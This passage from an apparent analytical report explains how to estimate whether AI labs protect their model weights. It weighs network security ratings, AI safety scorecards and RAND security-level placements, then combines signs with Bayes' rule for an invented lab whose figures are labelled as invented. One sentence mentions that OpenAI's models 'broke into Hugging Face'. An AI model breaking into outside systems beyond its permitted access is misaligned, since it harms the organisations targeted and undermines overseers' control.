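| Verisk, which supplies data to insurers | Breach probability below 1% for ratings of 700 or more, and nearly 3% for ratings below 500 |
| Bitsight | Companies rated 400 or lower were five times as likely to have a publicly disclosed breach as those rated 700 or higher |
| Advisen, which serves the insurance industry | Companies graded B or lower for botnet infections were more than twice as likely to have a disclosed breach |
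| Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker | The rating and 13 of its components correlated clearly with security incidents |

Bitsight sells these ratings, so it has an interest in showing that they work, and it chose which tests to list. The insurance companies also used Bitsight's data, but their results deserve somewhat more trust because an insurer that sets prices by a useless score will lose money.

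If Verisk's figures are right, a company with a very low rating is about three times as likely to have a breach as one with a high rating. Even so, about 97% of companies with very low ratings would have no breach, so a low rating is about as weak a warning as an auditor's report of a material weakness.

Figures from different tests shouldn't be combined. Bitsight's own test covered 27,458 companies and 2,671 breaches over two years, or about one breach for every ten companies. Verisk's probabilities are much lower, so it must have counted different events or a shorter period. Multiplying Verisk's probability by Bitsight's factor of five would therefore give a number that neither test supports.

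Bitsight's test may also be partly circular. Its ratings take public disclosures into account, so a breach can lower a company's rating. Bitsight describes ratings and breaches from the same two years, so the low ratings may not have come first. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem for the incidents they tested by using only measurements taken before each incident.

### What a scan can see of an AI lab

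AI labs rent much of their computing power from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the machines that hold a lab's weights may not appear under the lab's name. Edwards and colleagues warn that heavy use of cloud services can make an organisation's network look smaller than it is. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, had to treat the whole network of Linode, a hosting company, as the victim when a website it hosted for the city of Mansfield, Ohio, was hacked. A rating of an AI lab could similarly reflect only a few office systems and a public website, or the habits of a cloud provider's other customers.

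Even a complete map of a lab's machines would reveal little about the controls that matter most for protecting model weights. A scan can't show how many people can copy the weights, whether anyone reads the access logs, or whether an employee is misusing legitimate access. As for foreign states, Liu and colleagues say their method does not aim to predict highly targeted, politically motivated attacks, and mostly estimates how likely an organisation is to fall victim if attacked.

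Even a perfect scan of the labs' own addresses would probably have given no warning of Cathedral's break-in, the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview or the recorder at OpenAI.

Scans are better at finding things that a lab has published by mistake. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary on AI companies' security, mentions two such cases at Anthropic in March 2026. A badly configured content management system revealed information about Mythos Preview before Anthropic had announced it, and later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Neither mistake exposed model weights, but together they suggest that Anthropic's checks on what it published were weak that month, because two cases so close together are harder to dismiss as bad luck than one.

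In 2025, the cloud security company Wiz searched GitHub for passwords and access keys from 50 leading private AI companies and reported that 65% of them had leaked at least one. Wiz sells security products, but its commercial interest matters less here than Bitsight's because a leaked key is easy to verify.

When most companies leak keys, one leak is weak evidence about a particular company's controls. Suppose that 75% of companies with weak controls and 50% of those with strong controls had leaked a key (invented figures). A leak would then be only 1.5 times as likely at a company with weak controls. The assessor can learn more from what the key opened and how quickly the company cancelled it. Leaking a key to a store of private models is far worse than leaking one to a forgotten test account, and a company that ignores a researcher's warning about either has a problem with its response.

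A poor network rating could reasonably count as evidence, at perhaps 1.5 or 2 to 1, that outsiders can get into a lab's business systems. That range is a judgement, since nobody has tested these ratings on a large group of AI labs. A rating, good or bad, should hardly change the estimated risk of an insider or a state stealing model weights.

### Scorecards for AI labs

Some non-profit organisations rate AI companies specifically. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine of them on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts in AI and governance read the evidence and grade the areas they know well, and the index averages their grades. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where 4.0 is an A, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The lowest scores went to xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33).

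None of the 37 indicators measures how well a company protects its model weights. The table shows what each area mostly covers and which part relates most closely to the company's own security.

| Area | What the experts mostly grade | Closest link to the company's security |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests that the company reports | Rewards for outsiders who find flaws |
| Safety frameworks | Published policies | Promised measures to contain models |
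| Current harms | Test results and reported incidents | Protection of users' data |
| Existential safety | Published plans and research | Monitoring of models used inside the company |
| Governance and accountability | Company structure and policies for whistleblowers | Whether staff can safely report problems |
| Information sharing | What the company discloses | Reports of serious incidents |

The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it. Its index instead covers how they assess the cybersecurity risks their models create. A lab can therefore earn credit for testing how well its model hacks other organisations, even if it guards the model poorly.

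The index mainly scores documents. It also scores some practices, but usually relies on the companies' own descriptions, either in public or in the institute's survey, which five of the nine companies answered. The institute says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true. The outcomes the index scores are mostly safety tests of the models and evidence of harm to users, such as lawsuits over suicides. The index covers evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and before Anthropic searched its own test records.

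SaferAI, a risk management non-profit, ranks companies' published safety frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026. These frameworks include promises about security and other risks. The ratings can help an assessor see which lab has made the most specific promises, but not whether the lab has kept them.

An assessor should not treat the two scorecards as independent. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the section on safety frameworks, though the institute's own experts decide the grades. If both scorecards give a lab's framework a good mark, the two marks may be based on the same document.

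The experts who graded the companies also found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' conduct. The report concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Yet it gives Google DeepMind credit for linking its safety framework to RAND's security levels, which is itself a stated commitment. Naming a level lets outsiders hold the company to it later, but doesn't show that the company has reached it.

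Anthropic ranks first partly for its transparency, which the index cites as relatively strong. Its grade is therefore better evidence of a high disclosure rate than of strong controls. Similarly, a failing grade often means that the experts had little to read. DeepSeek and Mistral have published no full safety framework, but they release the weights of many of their models to the public, and those weights don't need protection from theft.

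The grades would be more useful if researchers had shown that they predict security lapses, but that is nearly impossible to show with nine companies. Even a correlation of 0.6 between grades and later lapses would not be statistically significant by the usual test. A company that publishes more would also probably have both better grades and more visible lapses.

### Where experts place the labs on RAND's scale

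The most direct estimates come from people who assign the labs a security level. In early December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, the level at which a lab can stop criminal gangs and insiders. The phrase "at or below SL3" comes from Mehta's summary and could in principle mean any level from SL1 to SL3. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli report on the same story, gives a narrower range, putting both companies at the third level or slightly below it.

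*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two unnamed people familiar with the matter gave the placement to the newspaper. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report.

The newspaper also quoted Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices. "Anthropic and OpenAI are not even fully at Rand SL-3," she said. Rosen put her name to the claim and would lose credibility if it proved wrong, so in that respect she is a better source than the two unnamed people. Neither Mehta nor Faisal reports whether she has seen either company's internal records.

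Earlier in the year, *Closing the AI Security Gap* similarly described the security of leading AI companies as broadly equivalent to SL3.

| | Financial Times report | *Closing the AI Security Gap* |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | OpenAI and Anthropic | Leading AI companies in general |
| Placement | At or just below SL3 | Roughly SL3 |
| Evidence | Assessments described by two unnamed people, and Rosen's judgement | Publicly reported incidents and the companies' own documents |
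| Inside access | None, according to Anthropic | No sign of any |

The two placements agree, but they are probably not independent. If RAND worked from outside, it must have relied largely on public material, including the companies' own reports and news coverage of incidents, as the commentary did. In that case, the agreement mainly shows that informed people read the public record the same way. The private record can look worse than the public one, as METR found with Anthropic's monitoring.

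Anthropic's objection is a reason to trust the assessments less, but it doesn't show that the true security level is higher. An assessor who can't see inside the company may miss both good and bad controls. Anthropic's August risk report also makes an exception for sophisticated insiders, which is consistent with a level below SL3.

The safer conclusion from the placement is that both labs can probably stop an SL2 attacker from taking the weights, but that their defences against gangs and insiders are uncertain. If the labs are "not even fully" at SL3, they haven't shown that they can stop a well-funded gang or an insider. News reports tend to summarise the placement as good enough against criminals but not against states, which would then be too generous. Even the conclusion about SL2 attackers is an inference from the placements and from the lack of any known theft, which is weak evidence.

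A single level also hides differences within a lab. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic already uses at least one measure from RAND's SL4 list, a control that allows only approved programs to run. It also limits how much data can leave its network, but without the hardware enforcement that SL4 requires. So Anthropic may be ahead of SL3 in some technical controls and behind it in protecting against insiders. Rosen's advice suggests where she thinks the gaps are. According to Mehta, she said that better security would require the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can see. In 2026, incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI exposed weaknesses in the last two areas.

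The level may also differ between models. The commentary argues that a company's most dangerous models are often ones it uses only internally, such as safeguard-free versions that researchers need for testing. A placement based on the company's main product might not apply to those versions, or to the research model that OpenAI kept in ordinary storage until July. Anyone who quotes an SL number should say which models it covers.

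These placements are still the best public estimates of the labs' overall security level and a reasonable starting point for judging OpenAI and Anthropic. They don't help rank the two companies, since both received the same placement. They also deserve much less confidence than a placement by inspectors who had tested the controls.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper, argues that publishing more documents can't replace such inspections, because many security details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits, ranging from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. If an SL number came with one of these levels, readers would know both how secure a lab appears to be and how thoroughly anyone has checked.

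Somebody would also have to require or organise the inspections. In a separate report on governing AI security, RAND considers a government programme that authorises AI developers for federal use, and an industry group that certifies companies. A government programme would give labs a strong incentive to pass, since a lab that failed would lose federal customers. An industry group could probably start sooner, but it would depend on the companies it certifies.

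## Combining the signs into one assessment

Until somebody organises such inspections, an assessor has to build an estimate from signs that are mostly weak. With Bayes' rule the arithmetic is easy, since the assessor only multiplies the starting odds by one likelihood ratio after another. It is harder to choose the ratios and to notice when several signs are really one fact. The assessor can work in this order:

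1. Name the attacker and the asset.
2. Set a starting probability.
3. Sort the signs by underlying cause.
4. Give each group of signs a likelihood ratio, with a lowest and a highest plausible value.
5. Multiply the starting odds by the ratios.
6. Repeat the calculation with other values to see which ones matter.
7. Write down what would change the result.

Hardy, Benford and colleagues (2017) set out a similar sequence for the European Food Safety Authority in *Guidance on the use of the weight of evidence approach*. They ask assessors to record every step in enough detail for others to repeat it, to mark where they relied on judgement, and to list any evidence they left out. These records matter even more for AI labs, because nearly every number is a judgement. One difference is that their method groups evidence by type, although different types, such as an arrest, a complaint and a job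 advert, can all come from the same weakness.

### An invented lab

Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a lab meets SL3 for its model weights, meaning it would probably stop a criminal gang or an insider from stealing them.

Expert estimates of where labs stand can supply the starting probability. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading labs were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much lower. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force but was giving a personal estimate. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* placed the leading companies at roughly SL3. Given these two views, a starting probability of 25% (odds of 1 to 3) is reasonable, but so is 10% or 50%.

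The later estimate is a risky starting point for assessing a real lab. The commentary cites OpenAI's 2023 break-in and Anthropic's lapses of spring 2026, so an assessor who started from that estimate and then factored in those incidents would count them twice.

The assessor finds five signs:

- Police arrest an engineer for copying files from a research store that also holds model weights. He had no need to open it for his job.
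- Several employees tell a reporter that hundreds of people can open the store.
- The lab advertises a dozen jobs on a new team that will manage access to the store.
- The lab discloses, within a week, that its monitoring caught somebody misusing a contractor's account.
- A rating company gives the lab's public network a low score.

Each of the first three signs alone would favour weak controls by 2 to 1. However, all three arise because too many people can open the store. Once the assessor knows that, a job advert for people to fix it adds almost nothing, so the three together get a ratio of 0.5, the same as one alone. The prompt self-report gets 1.2 because it is evidence of good detection but also of a lapse. The low network score gets 0.7.

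1/3 × 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.14

Odds of 0.14 to 1 are a probability of about 12% that the lab meets SL3. An assessor who mistakenly treated the first three signs as independent would multiply by 0.5 three times and get about 3%, a quarter of that.

### What dependent signs are worth

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which also multiplies many indicators together, warns against this mistake with Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same newspaper to check it. The paper adds that two newspapers relying on one wire report would be better evidence than two copies of one newspaper, but worse than two independent accounts.

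In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated the exact weight of such reports in a simple simulated world. Each report was right 65% of the time, so a single report counted about 1.9 to 1, close to the 2 to 1 in the example. The table applies their values for three agreeing reports from one source to the invented lab's first three signs.

| Correlation between the reports | Three reports are worth | Ratio for the three signs | Probability that the lab meets SL3 |
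|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 independent reports | 0.13 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.31 | 8% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.41 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 12% |

Most of the change comes as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.3, so noticing that signs are related matters more than knowing how closely. This helps because finding a shared cause doesn't tell us how strong the correlation is. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) proves that a common origin is compatible with any degree of correlation.

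Counting a group of signs once is cautious, but it discards evidence unless the signs are pure copies. Shao and colleagues also told AI models to count each source once. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and their answers got worse. An assessor should therefore ask why the signs agree before merging them.

People usually make the opposite mistake and count shared information more than once. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked participants to estimate a number from several reports. In one round, four computers produced the estimates 12, 9, 10 and 0. Participants saw the 12 directly, but an intermediary averaged each of the other three with the 12, so participants saw 10.5, 11 and 6 instead. The best answer is the average of the original estimates, 7.75. Averaging the reports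 participants saw gives 9.9, because all four include the 12.

The typical participant's answer was about two-thirds of the way from the right answer to the naive one. Higher pay for accuracy barely helped, but the typical error disappeared in a simpler version of the task, according to the Enke and Zimmermann appendix. This suggests an assessor should draw a diagram of which signs come from which causes before multiplying anything.

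### Where the ratios come from

Nobody has measured these ratios for AI labs, so they have to come from expert judgement. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested one way to collect such judgement. Each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then see one another's answers, discuss them and privately revise their own. The organiser averages the revised answers.

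Hemming and colleagues tried this with 76 people in eight groups, who predicted 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The group averages were almost always more accurate than the individual predictions, and the second round improved the estimates further. The paper also cites research in which experience and reputation did not predict who would judge best, so a mixed panel is safer than one famous expert.

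Reef measurements arrive within months, but the truth about a lab's controls may never come out, so nobody can score a panel on it. Even so, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used the method in a neighbouring field, with nine cybersecurity experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that the experts need not reach a consensus. That helps here, because forced agreement would hide how uncertain the ratio is.

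The organiser should average the experts' ratios by multiplying them and taking the nth root, where n is the number of ratios. If one expert says 4 and another says 1/4, their estimates are equally strong in opposite directions, so the combined ratio should be 1. An ordinary average gives 2.1, which wrongly favours strong controls.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) explores whether AI models could replace the experts. This would be cheap, but ten copies of one model probably share many of their errors, so they should count as far fewer than ten experts.

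A panel that judges each sign separately will also miss how the signs relate to each other. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes this problem in medicine, where researchers have often studied two tests only in isolation. To combine the results, they then usually have to assume that the tests err independently, which the review calls a strong assumption. A panel should therefore judge each group of related signs as a whole.

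### Ranges and sensitivity

The table changes one value at a time in the invented lab's calculation, then all three ratios together.

| Value changed | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability (25%) | 10% | 4% | 50% | 30% |
| Too many people can open the store (0.5) | 0.3 | 8% | 0.8 | 18% |
| Prompt self-report (1.2) | 0.9 | 10% | 1.5 | 15% |
| Low network score (0.7) | 0.5 | 9% | 1.0 | 17% |
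| All three ratios | | 4% | | 29% |

The assessor should report the result as "about 12%, plausibly 4% to 29%". The top of that range is above the starting 25%, so the evidence may slightly favour the lab, though this is unlikely. *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods* (2014) shows that, when there are two hypotheses and the ratios can vary freely, combining all the lowest ratios and all the highest gives the exact limits of the range. If some combinations are impossible, the range may be wider than necessary.

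The starting probability affects the result most, so the assessor should spend the next hour refining it rather than the network score. When the starting probability and the ratios both vary, the result ranges from under 2% to 55%. A regulator who would license the lab only if it had at least a 50% chance of meeting SL3 can still use this result, because almost every combination leads to refusal. A regulator with a 15% threshold would need better evidence to decide.

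The last step, before more news arrives, is to write down what would change the estimate, which makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome finding later. Moving the estimate to even odds would take new evidence favouring the lab by about 7 to 1. An outside inspection confirming that only 20 people can copy the weights might provide most of that, but another security certificate would not.

### Three estimates instead of one

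The 12% figure doesn't show which defences are weak, so the assessor should repeat the calculation for each of the three questions about theft, using ratios that fit each question. These figures are also invented.

| | Outsiders could not take the weights | An insider could not take them | The lab would notice in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Too many people can open the store | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
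| Prompt self-report | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Low network score | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Resulting probability | 41% | 18% | 35% |

The open store mainly helps insiders, though it also helps a hacker who steals an employee's password. The network score has no bearing on the risk from insiders. The self-report matters most for detection, where it slightly outweighs the other signs.

A customer worried about hackers and a government worried about spies would draw different conclusions from this table, and the lab could see where to spend money. SL3 requires protection against both outsiders and insiders, which is why 12% is lower than either of the first two results. (Multiplying 41% by 18% gives 7%, but that would assume that the two kinds of protection are unrelated.)

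### Comparing two labs

Suppose a second invented lab publishes nothing, has had no arrests and has no network rating. With no signs to adjust it, the lab's estimate stays at 25%, twice the first lab's. An assessor who ranked the labs by these estimates would favor the second only because it has no public evidence to assess.

Readers are likely to make this mistake. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017) reports experiments in which evidence reached people selectively, and many participants ignored the information they could not see. The second lab's 25% describes labs in general, so the assessor should label it that way and give it a wider range.

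Hospital infection rates again show that openness can easily be mistaken for poor quality. *Beyond the operating room*, a review of infections after bowel surgery, cites a study in which hospitals with better audits recorded higher infection rates. *Beyond the Reported Numbers* (2026) found that hospitals in south-east Romania reported very different mixes of infections, and attributes the differences mostly to testing capacity and reporting culture.

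A fair comparison of labs needs at least three adjustments:

- **Size.** Divide everyday mistakes by headcount, but not the risk of losing the weights.
- **Exposure.** Compare labs that attract about as much interest from thieves and reporters.
- **Reporting duty.** Compare only the kinds of incident that both labs had to disclose or that outsiders could have found at either.

Even careful matching can fail, as it did when Howell and colleagues compared the reporting rates of similar English hospitals.

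Adding a scorecard, such as the Future of Life Institute's, to a count of lapses won't correct the bias either. The institute gives labs credit for transparency and a lapse count penalises them for it, but nobody knows whether the two errors are the same size. If the ranges for two labs overlap heavily after these adjustments, the assessor should say that the labs can't be ranked on this evidence.

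### Updating the estimate over time

A lapse should count for less once someone independent verifies the repair. Suppose outside testers confirm that the invented lab has restricted its research store to a few people. The three signs would then be evidence of an old weakness, though they would still suggest that the lab was slow to notice such things. Their ratio might rise from 0.5 to 0.85, which would raise the estimate from 12% to 19%. If the lab only announces the repair, the ratio should rise much less.

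A repeated lapse counts for more because it is also evidence that the repair failed. Suppose a second engineer copies files from the same store after the lab has announced a fix. If announced repairs fail 15% of the time at strong labs and 45% at weak ones (invented figures), the repeat multiplies the odds by 1/3. The original ratio of 0.5 still applies, so the estimate falls to about 4%.

When new details emerge about an old lapse, an assessor should replace its ratio rather than add another one. For example, when Anthropic corrected its account of its July test incidents, the right response was to reassess those incidents. Multiplying in another ratio for each correction would penalise the company several times for the same events. The simplest safeguard is to keep a dated list of groups and ratios and recalculate from the starting odds each time.

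A rising count may only reflect better reporting, as it probably did among Denmark's air traffic controllers. English acute hospitals filed 66,931 incident reports between 2003 and 2005, when the national system was new, and 1,093,091 in a single year by 2013, according to Howell and colleagues. The benefits of monitoring can also take years to appear. *Beyond the operating room* cites two studies in which the benefit of tracking infections was clearest after the fifth year. A lab that starts searching its records properly will probably look worse before its security improves.

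### Common errors

| Error | One-line test |
|---|---|
| Hindsight | Would this lapse have seemed so likely the day before it happened? |
| Mistaking severity for information | Would the verdict on the controls be the same if the failure had done no harm? |
| Counting press volume as evidence | How many people saw the facts for themselves? |
| Counting promises as controls | Could an inspector find it working today? |

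Hindsight makes a lapse look more predictable than it was, and the lab more careless. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports an experiment in which participants put the probability of an outcome at about 61% under hindsight instructions and 50% under foresight instructions. Those who began with hindsight lowered their estimates from 59% to 49% when then asked to judge as if in foresight. Asking the question in the table may therefore remove much of the bias.

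The harm a lapse caused is harder to ignore. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 692 people rated a decision to go ahead with a heart operation that had an 8% death rate, on a scale from −3 to 3. When a doctor had made the decision, they rated it 1.81 on average if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed. Even participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count rated the decision lower after a failure. The harm from a lab's lapse matters for deciding how urgently to act, but what the intruder could have reached is better evidence about the lab's controls.

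Press coverage misleads because many articles repeat one source. Enke and Zimmermann found that people double-counted the shared information even when they read just two newspaper articles about overlapping economic forecasts. Shao and colleagues give a standard formula for how much such repeated reports are worth. If the reports' errors are normally distributed with equal variance and correlation ρ, k reports are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.6, a hundred articles are worth 1.7 independent reports, and a thousand are worth hardly any more.

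Promises are easy to mistake for controls because labs' safety policies describe both in similar language. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the policies of 12 companies, defines their security for model weights as measures that "will be taken". A promise should get a ratio close to 1 when the lab makes it. A promise that names a measure and a date is more useful later, because the assessor can check on that date whether the lab has kept it.
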